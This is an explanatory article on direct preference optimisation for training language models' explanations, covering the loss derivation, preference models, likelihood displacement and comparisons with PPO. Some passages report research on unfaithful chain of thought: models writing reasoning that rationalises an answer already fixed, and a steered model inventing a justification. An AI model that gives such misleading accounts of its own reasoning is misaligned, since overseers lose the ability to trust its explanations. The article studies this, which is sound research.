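# Direct Preference Optimisation: Training Language Models on Preferred and Rejected Explanations

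## Explanations, preference pairs and the models involved

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". Training raises the likelihood of the preferred response over that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and tested it on film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Researchers have since applied it to the explanations that models give for their own answers.

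A small example shows what such training has to work with. Someone asks a model whether a wooden spoon or a steel spoon conducts electricity. The model answers "steel", and in support of that answer it may give any of these explanations:

- A: Electrons move freely in metals.
- B: Steel is shiny and heavy.
- C: Spoons are usually steel.

Most readers would prefer A without a second thought. Whether a trainer should label it "preferred" depends on what the explanation is for.

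### The probability of an explanation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes, as Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on RLHF, describes, by repeating that one step. The probability of a whole explanation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of the ones before it. Practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

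log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response with its n tokens, and π is the policy, which is the model in training viewed as a probability distribution over responses. If an explanation has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, its joint probability is their product, 0.18. The natural logarithms of the four probabilities are −0.69, −0.22, −0.11 and −0.69, and they add up to −1.71, the logarithm of 0.18. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.000014 and a log-probability of about −11. No term in the sum can be greater than zero, so a long explanation usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is.

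The simplest way to use this quantity is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with good explanations and raises the log-probability of each explanation. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, the loss is the same as in the model's original training on raw text, except that it skips the prompt tokens, so the model learns to predict only the responses. Each training step on explanation A makes "Electrons" more likely as the first word, "move" more likely after "Electrons", and so on to the full stop.

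SFT gives the model no direct signal about B and C. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so making A more likely must lower the total probability of the others, but the data don't specify that B should become less likely. B's probability may stay the same while many rarer wordings lose probability. It may even rise, because B is also a short statement about metal and training on one text tends to make similar texts more likely. SFT also requires someone who can write A. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write a good one.

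Preference pairs supply the missing comparison. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert illustrates them with two explanations of why the sky is blue. The preferred one names Rayleigh scattering and describes the mechanism in a sentence, while the rejected one vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The two differ in accuracy, detail and tone, and the label does not record which of these differences led to the preference.

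### Explaining after the answer, or before it

In a post-hoc explanation, the prompt contains both the question and the answer, and the response is only the explanation. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this set-up with two Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. It is then prompted with the question and its own answer, and writes five different explanations of up to 400 tokens each. A preference pair compares two of these explanations for the same answer. In the spoon example, the answer "steel" is in the prompt, so the loss contains no term for its probability.

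The answer can still change, because the same weights produce both the explanation and the answer, and training changes those weights. Admoni and colleagues test one arrangement that avoids this, in which the original model still answers and the fine-tuned copy only explains.

In a chain of thought the model writes its reasoning first and its answer last, and the response holds both. The log-probability then has two parts:

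log π(reasoning, answer | question) = log π(reasoning | question) + log π(answer | question, reasoning)

A preference pair trains the answer along with the reasoning. For example, a preferred response might reason from free electrons to "steel", and a rejected one from the warmth of wood to "wood". Training can widen the gap between them through the reasoning, the final word, or both, and nobody has specified which. If both responses end in "steel", they differ mostly in their reasoning, so the pair is closer to a comparison of explanations.

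Reasoning written before an answer may not have produced that answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of question with two possible answers. They recorded each model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and used a linear probe to predict the final answer from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Scores were lower on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task, which suggests that the models worked out those answers while writing the reasoning.

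A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one case the model's reasoning changed to fit the new answer, claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, the questions were short and the models were small, and pushes of either kind flipped few answers in a model built for extended reasoning. When the experimenters replaced the chain of thought with a misleading one, every model changed its early answer more than half the time on one of the four tasks.

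*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to rationalise a predetermined answer, which can happen inside a chain of thought. In "post-hoc explanation", the word "post-hoc" means only that the answer is in the prompt and the explanation comes after it.

### Correctness, plausibility and faithfulness

Explanation A gives the best scientific account in the spoon example. But if the model cannot reason about conduction and chose "steel" because it associates shiny, heavy objects with electricity, then B rather than A describes the reason for its answer.

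An explanation is correct if its claims are true and support the answer. It is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued strongly for keeping plausibility and faithfulness separate, since an explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which learns to produce convincing text that need not reflect the decision it is supposed to explain. SFT on explanation A closely resembles this case.

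Correctness is different from both faithfulness and plausibility. Everything B says is true, but weight and shine are not why steel conducts. A true explanation is not necessarily faithful. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can answer wrongly and still faithfully report the reasoning that led to its answer. Had the model answered "wood" because wood feels warm, "wood feels warm" would be a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) warn in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that reasoning can look coherent and logical but rest on false facts. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A child might accept B when an electrician would not, and Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about patients and doctors.

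At least on one rough measure of faithfulness, knowing that an answer is right gives almost no information about whether its explanation is faithful. Admoni and colleagues scored how far an explanation and the answer it explains draw on the same words of the question. Average scores ranged from about 11 to 22 out of 100. The averages for right and wrong answers never differed by more than 1.1 points, and which was higher varied across models and datasets.

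C could be the faithful explanation even though it looks like the weakest of the three. The number of steel spoons in the world has no bearing on what steel conducts, but the model may have chosen "steel" because the word often appears near "spoon" in the training text. The wording of an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful, and there is no general rule for deciding. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varied with the kind of explanation, the model and the task. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

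The effect of DPO therefore depends on the source of the label. A physics teacher shown A and B would prefer A. Many such labels will make a model's explanations more correct, or at least more convincing to physics teachers. A test that compares each explanation with what drove the answer would label B as preferred if shine and weight drove it. The prompt, the responses and the loss are the same in both cases, but training moves the model in opposite directions. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that labels from human readers train plausibility, and improve faithfulness only where the two coincide. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that current training, including RLHF, makes explanations more plausible but less faithful, though they present this as a possibility and an argument about incentives.

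Both labels are valid. A pupil who wants to learn about conduction needs A, while an engineer who wants to know when the model will fail needs B, because a model that relies on shine and weight will go wrong on graphite, which is dull and light but conducts well.

### The older route, and the stages DPO removes

Before DPO, training on preferences usually meant RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as starting with SFT. The resulting model then writes two responses to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. The trainer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. This network often starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer to produce the score. The trainer adjusts it to score preferred responses above rejected ones, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts a difference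 in scores into a probability of preference.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes a fresh explanation, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring explanations more likely, over and over. The aim is to maximise the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses of

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π_ref is the reference model (the SFT model, frozen) and β, or beta, is a positive coefficient that sets the price of departing from it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, so the second part of the expression is the KL penalty. It exists because the reward model has learned only from text of the kind the SFT model writes, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. A reward model that has seen many explanations like A might score anything with the word "electrons" highly. Without the penalty,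 the policy could end up putting electrons into explanations of rainfall and inflation. The penalty also preserves variety, where reward alone would favour a single high-scoring response.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes this as collapsing both into one supervised-style loss. Training no longer requires sampling explanations from the policy, so the preference pairs can be prepared in advance. DPO keeps the preference data, the reference model and, normally, the SFT stage. Its loss is still derived from the objective above, including the penalty.

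KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Pretend that A, B and C are the only explanations possible. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after some training the policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For each explanation, take the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's (the log-ratio), weight it by the policy's probability, and add up:

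0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.0851

If the two models agreed exactly, every log-ratio would be zero, and so would their sum. If the policy's probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence would be about 0.60, seven times as large. Swapping the two models in the first calculation gives 0.092 instead of 0.085, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

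The direction affects what the penalty discourages. If the reference model gives an explanation a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.2, that explanation alone contributes 0.2 × ln 200, or about 1.06. The direction that RLHF uses therefore heavily penalises the policy for favouring text that the reference model would hardly ever write. Real models have too many possible responses to add up, so trainers estimate the sum by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratios, as Lambert shows in a few lines of code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

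Some newer reinforcement learning recipes omit the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, both trained to use tools, among the models whose developers dropped it. The reference model is harder to remove from DPO because its probabilities are part of the loss.

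## How the loss is derived from a model of preferences

The DPO loss combines the KL-penalised objective and the Bradley–Terry model, both taken from the older method. Rafailov and colleagues solved the objective algebraically and substituted the solution into the Bradley–Terry formula. The resulting loss is made entirely of probabilities that a language model can compute.

### The Bradley–Terry model

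Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. It gives every response a reward r(x, y), a single number for how good response y is for prompt x. Nobody can observe this number directly, but it governs people's choices:

p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

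Suppose that, in the spoon example, explanation A ("Electrons move freely in metals") has a reward of 1, while B ("Steel is shiny and heavy") and C ("Spoons are usually steel") each have a reward of 0. Under this model, readers choose A over B about 73 times in 100 and B over C half the time. The 27 choices of B over A are ordinary variation, so a trainer has no reason to discard them.

The trainer fits a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. DPO keeps this loss but replaces r with an expression in terms of the policy's probabilities.

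### Four steps to the loss

**Step 1: the objective.** For each prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

As before, π_ref is the reference model and β the price of departing from it.

**Step 2: the best policy.** The solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by the normaliser Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

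The exponential follows from a condition that the best policy must meet. At the optimum, moving a small amount of probability from one explanation to another cannot raise the objective, so adding probability must change the objective at the same rate for every explanation. Differentiating the objective gives this rate as r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], apart from a constant that is the same for every explanation. Setting the rate equal to some number c(x) for every y and solving for π gives the reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), times a factor that depends only on the prompt. Since the probabilities must add up to one, that factor is 1/Z(x).

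This argument finds a point of balance. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it is the maximum by rewriting the objective as

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

For the spoon example, let the reference probabilities of A, B and C be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and let β be 1.

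| Explanation | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.405 | 0.705 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.372 | −0.295 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.223 | −0.295 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.344. Explanation A's probability roughly doubles, while those of B and C shrink but stay in a ratio of 5 to 3. The best policy scores 0.295 on the objective. Staying at the reference model would score 0.2, since A's reward of 1 comes up a fifth of the time and there is no KL penalty. Writing A every time would get the full reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 1.609, for a score of −0.609.

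**Step 3: the reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the table, A's log-ratio of 0.705 plus log Z of 0.295 gives its reward of 1. B's log-ratio and log Z cancel, giving its reward of 0. The first term on the right side of the equation is the implicit reward.

The formula is of little use on its own because nobody can compute Z for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible explanations of 50 tokens, and Z sums over all of them and over explanations of every other length.

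**Step 4: substitution.** The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log Z(x), so it subtracts away:

p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log [π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

In the example, the difference between the log-ratios of A and B is 0.705 − (−0.295) = 1, the same as the difference between their rewards. The probabilities of the two explanations under the two models are therefore enough to calculate the difference in rewards.

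The best policy π* is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in its place, where θ stands for the model's weights. It then looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable:

Loss = −average of log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

The expression inside σ is β times the margin. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If 73% of the labels on A and B favour A, the average loss on those pairs is lowest at a margin of 1, where it is 0.582. If all of them favour A, the loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes.

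The derivation also works for rankings. Admoni and colleagues sample five explanations for each answer. A trainer who has ranked all five could use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of five, then the best of the remaining four, and so on. Z cancels from the probability of each choice in the same way.

### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

Adding 5 to the rewards of A, B and C doesn't change readers' choices, because the differences between the rewards stay the same. It doesn't change the best policy either, because it multiplies every exp(r/β), and therefore Z, by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same choices and the same best policy.

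This means that a trainer cannot tell from comparisons whether the explanations of a given answer are all excellent or all dreadful. It also means that implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts. An explanation about spoons with an implicit reward of 0.7 is not necessarily better than one about rainfall with a reward of 0.2, because nothing in the data puts the two prompts on a common scale.

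DPO only works with rewards of the form β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]. This doesn't limit which reward-based preferences it can represent, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and β is positive. Under those conditions, Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper shows that each class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of this form, and an accompanying proposition shows that it contains only one. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any member of the class gives that reward. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 become 0.705, −0.295 and −0.295, which are the log-ratios in the table.

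So in principle DPO gives up nothing by dropping the separate reward model. But the theorem shows only that *some* policy matches the reward, and that policy may be any distribution over responses. A particular network may be unable to produce it, and a finite set of pairs may not determine it uniquely. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also point out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that lowering the loss raises expected reward.

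Nor does the theorem concern what the reward measures, which still depends on the source of the labels.

### When readers disagree

The Bradley–Terry model gives each explanation a single number as its reward, so it cannot represent some patterns of choice. If readers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A's reward must be 1 higher than B's, and B's must be 1 higher than C's. A's reward is then 2 higher than C's, so under the model readers must choose A over C 88% of the time.

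A group's preferences may not fit this model. Suppose an electrician ranks three explanations A, B, C, a child ranks them B, C, A, and a shopkeeper ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. With equal numbers of each pair, the best fit gives all three explanations the same reward, so the DPO loss is lowest when the policy stays at the reference model, even though each reader has a firm opinion.

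People often disagree about which of two responses is better. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from two trained models, two judges of the same pair agreed 65% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the summaries were close in quality. But it could also mean that some judges wanted detail and others brevity, and the loss doesn't distinguish between these cases.

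Automatic labels cause a different problem. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward difference from variation in the labels. If a program scores two explanations for faithfulness and always marks the higher-scoring one as preferred, its labels have no such variation, so they don't distinguish a near tie from a large difference.

### Responses missing from the data

The policy affects the loss on a pair only through its probabilities for the two responses. Suppose that the data contain comparisons of A with B but none involving C. At the best margin of 1, the policy must make A 1.087 times as likely as B. The best policy in the table does so, with probabilities of 0.405, 0.372 and 0.223 for A, B and C. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.050, 0.046 and 0.904. The two have the same DPO loss, but on the original objective, with its KL penalty, the first scores 0.295 and the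 second −0.77.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example, in which the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two responses and zero to a third, and the only preference pair compares the first two. DPO can reach its minimum loss with a policy that produces the third response 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning cannot reach this policy because the KL penalty on the third response would be infinite. The paper proves more generally that every policy that RLHF can reach by training a reward model on the pairs minimises the DPO loss, as do some policies that RLHF cannot reach.

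The case depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which Theorem 1 rules out and which language models practically never assign. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on 8 prompts with 8 possible responses each, leaving many pairs out of the data. With DPO, the probability of one response missing from the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Reinforcement learning kept such responses rare, even though its reward model also scored some of them too highly, because it applies the penalty to the responses it samples during training.

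In a larger test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on preferences about safety. The model had learned from a different dataset how to follow instructions, and after DPO only 55.4% of its responses were safe. When they first fine-tuned it on the safe responses in the preference data and used the result as the reference model, 71.8% of responses were safe after DPO. This supports their view that DPO works less well when the pairs differ from the model's own writing. A model trained on pairs of explanations written by someone else may therefore drift towards explanations that nobody has compared.

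### Policies the model cannot represent

Step 2 of the derivation lets the policy be any distribution over responses, as if the probability of each response to each prompt could be set separately. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so making one explanation more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out how this affects DPO in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

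A given network can express only certain implicit rewards, whatever its weights. If the true reward, or one equivalent to it, is among them, DPO finds the right policy, given enough data. Otherwise the model is what statisticians call misspecified, and DPO finds the reward whose predicted preferences differ least from the true ones. Each pair of responses counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which pairs the trainer collected.

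Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can go with three responses and a single adjustable weight. In terms of explanations, let one be technical, one everyday and one garbled, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Readers like the everyday explanation best. The untrained model gives each a probability of one third. Its one weight, θ, trades technical language against everyday language:

probabilities of (technical, everyday, garbled) = (exp θ, exp(−θ), 1) / (exp θ + exp(−θ) + 1)

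Now suppose that all the data compare the technical explanation with the garbled one, that none of the labels is wrong, and that β is 1. The technical explanation's true reward is 1 higher, so the loss is lowest when θ = 1, which fits the data perfectly. But raising θ also makes the everyday explanation, readers' favourite, less likely. The probabilities become 0.67 for the technical explanation, 0.09 for the everyday one and 0.24 for the garbled one, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85.

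If the data compare the technical explanation with the everyday one instead, the best value of θ is −0.5. The probability of the everyday explanation rises to 0.51 and the average reward to 1.20. Equal numbers of all three comparisons also move θ in the right direction, so the failure occurs only when the model is limited and the dataset is lopsided.

Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data, labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly and perfect minimisation of the loss, so shortfalls in these cannot explain DPO's failure in their example. Gaps in coverage cannot explain it either, since the reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the average reward in the same setting, because it accounts for the effect of θ on all three responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives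 an earlier, milder example in which, according to Gopalan and colleagues, DPO leaves the policy unchanged.

It is much less clear how much this matters in a network with billions of weights. The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the network cannot express, and a penalty confines them to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. After training with AuxDPO on a general preference dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO.

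These gains don't prove that misspecification was limiting DPO's performance, because the extra numbers also change training in other ways. A further experiment fits the theory better. Gopalan and colleagues trained only a small part of the network, which shrinks the set of rewards it can express, and AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the first experiment tested which does so more efficiently. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, given openings of 2 to 8 tokens. They used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward and also to label the pairs. The more positive continuation was always labelled as preferred, so the labels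 lacked the random variation that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The experimenters did 22 training runs across all methods, with different settings, and measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives a frontier, the highest reward that each method achieves at each KL divergence. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had no learned reward model that could be wrong, so its lower reward suggests that PPO's problem was in the optimisation.

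The second experiment used Reddit posts and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always writes its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate fell much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

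DPO's lead on Reddit summaries depended somewhat on the judge's instructions. When GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods directly, it preferred DPO's 47% of the time if asked which better covered the important points, and 54% if the prompt also asked about concision. Human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the concision prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices with it were closer to people's.

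The dialogue experiments had no working PPO baseline. A publicly available model trained with PPO did no better than the base version of Pythia-2.8B, the starting point for DPO, at any prompt or temperature tried. The experiments instead compared DPO with a procedure in which a fine-tuned model wrote 128 responses and a reward model picked the best one. DPO matched or beat this procedure, which requires a lot of compute.

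### What later comparisons found

PPO's results have improved since 2023, partly because researchers learned to tune it. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems. A basic PPO set-up lowered its success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the reward signal, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy raised it to 44.4%. With these changes, PPO also beat DPO on dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. On harder contest problems, PPO solved 22.4%, while a model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset solved none.

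The gap shrinks when the tasks are more varied. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with DPO and PPO on the same five datasets and tested them on 11 benchmarks. PPO led by 0.7 points on average; it was 2.9 points ahead on coding and 1.3 ahead on reasoning, but 2.5 behind on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 preference datasets, the average score of DPO-trained models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

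Much of PPO's advantage may come from training on fresh responses. Lanchantin and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solved 47.4% of the problems in a mathematics test. Ordinary DPO, with pairs prepared in advance, raised this to 53.7%. When they built pairs from the model's newer responses during training, DPO scored 57% to 59%, about the same as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. On general instructions, DPO with fresh responses at every step won 83.1% of comparisons in one benchmark, against 75.2% for GRPO and 53.2% for ordinary DPO. Both versions of DPO used the same loss, so the main weakness of ordinary DPO seems to be stale data.

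The ranking of training methods can change with model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen models on school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, online reinforcement learning scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, though Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size. Li also compared 20 versions of the DPO loss, including the original, with five training runs each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the original. On a harder mathematics test, the five main methods scored within about half a point of one another.

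Developers still compare offline and online versions of DPO. The report on the open model *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes trials of ordinary DPO, a length-adjusted version, DPO on fresh responses, and combinations of offline and online training. Like the other comparisons, these trials measured general performance, not whether the models' explanations were faithful.

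## What a training step does to the two explanations

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected explanations under both the policy and a frozen reference model. A training step can change only the policy's log-probabilities. The loss falls whenever the preferred explanation's log-probability increases relative to the rejected one's. This can happen even when both fall, if the rejected explanation's falls further.

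### One batch, step by step

Rafailov and colleagues give the loss as a short piece of code, with a default batch size of 64. For each batch, the trainer

1. runs the policy over each prompt and its two explanations, and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each explanation;
2. does the same with the reference model, which makes four log-probabilities per pair;
3. subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's for each explanation, which gives two log-ratios;
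4. subtracts the rejected explanation's log-ratio from the preferred one's, which gives the margin;
5. computes −log σ(β · margin) for every pair and averages over the batch, which gives the loss;
6. changes the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and leaves the reference model alone.

Since the reference model never changes, the trainer can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them.

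Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reference model gives the preferred explanation a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Before training, the model is therefore about seven times as likely to write the rejected explanation. The table shows the start of training and two possible outcomes.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
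| First outcome | −39 | −41 | 1 and −3 | 4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |
| Second outcome | −44 | −46 | −4 and −8 | 4 | 0.513 | 0.401 |

*From r to Q* (2024) writes the loss token by token, with each log-ratio as a sum over the tokens of the response. The loss is the same whether a rise of 1 in the preferred explanation's log-ratio comes from one decisive token or from fifty tokens that each gained 0.02.

### The gradient and its weight

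The last column of the table comes from the gradient, which determines how the policy's parameters θ change. For one pair it is

−β · σ(−β · margin) · [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

Each ∇ log π_θ term is the direction in parameter space that raises that explanation's log-probability fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the preferred explanation's log-probability up and the rejected one's down.

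The factor σ(−β · margin) is the pair's weight, which is separate from the network's weights. It is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a reader would choose the rejected explanation. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.401 at a margin of 4 and 0.047 at a margin of 30, so a pair that the policy already separates well has little further effect. A pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order, with a margin of −30, has a weight of 0.953.

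With β at 0.1, the weight shrinks slowly. It falls to half its starting value when the margin reaches about 11, and by then the probability of the preferred explanation relative to the rejected one has grown by a factor of about 60,000. Training on a pair therefore keeps pushing the two probabilities apart long after the policy has the explanations in the right order. A larger β would make the weight shrink sooner.

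The reference model enters the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, training would raise one log-probability and lower the other regardless of where either started. Rafailov and colleagues tested such a method, unlikelihood training, as a baseline. On Reddit posts it produced mostly meaningless text, and one of their sample summaries consists of "girl" followed by "when" over and over. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a shrinking weight, training can always reduce the loss by making the rejected response even less likely.

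### The same margin at lower probabilities

The two outcomes in the first table have the same margin, loss and weight, but the models are very different. In the first, the preferred explanation is 2.7 times as likely as before training. In the second, it is only e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, times as likely, and the rejected explanation's probability has fallen by an even larger factor. The losses are equal because the loss depends only on the difference between the two explanations' changes in log probability.

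Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

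In the spoon example too, displacement can go unnoticed, because comparisons of A with B don't limit the probability of C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.100, 0.092 and 0.808 has the same loss, to rounding, as the best policy. But it halves A's original probability of 0.2 and produces C ("Spoons are usually steel") about four times out of five.

A trainer who watches only the loss or the margin cannot distinguish these policies. Recording the two log-ratios separately shows the fall in A's probability, and the code from 2023 already returns an implicit reward for each response. The trainer still has to sample from the policy to find out what it now generates instead of A.

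### Why the preferred explanation falls

The loss permits displacement, but that doesn't explain why it happens, since every step pushes the preferred explanation up. The cause is that both explanations depend on the same parameters. Write g_w for the gradient of the preferred explanation's log-probability and g_l for that of the rejected one. A small step of plain gradient descent then has these effects, where s is the learning rate times β times the weight:

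- change in log π_θ(y_w | x) = s · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)
- change in log π_θ(y_l | x) = s · (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)
- change in the margin = s · ‖g_w − g_l‖²

The change in the margin is s‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the preferred explanation becomes less probable whenever the overlap g_w · g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w is (1, 0), g_l is (2, 1) and s is 0.1, the preferred explanation's log-probability changes by 0.1 × (1 − 2) = −0.1 and the rejected one's by 0.1 × (2 − 5) = −0.3, so the margin grows by 0.2.

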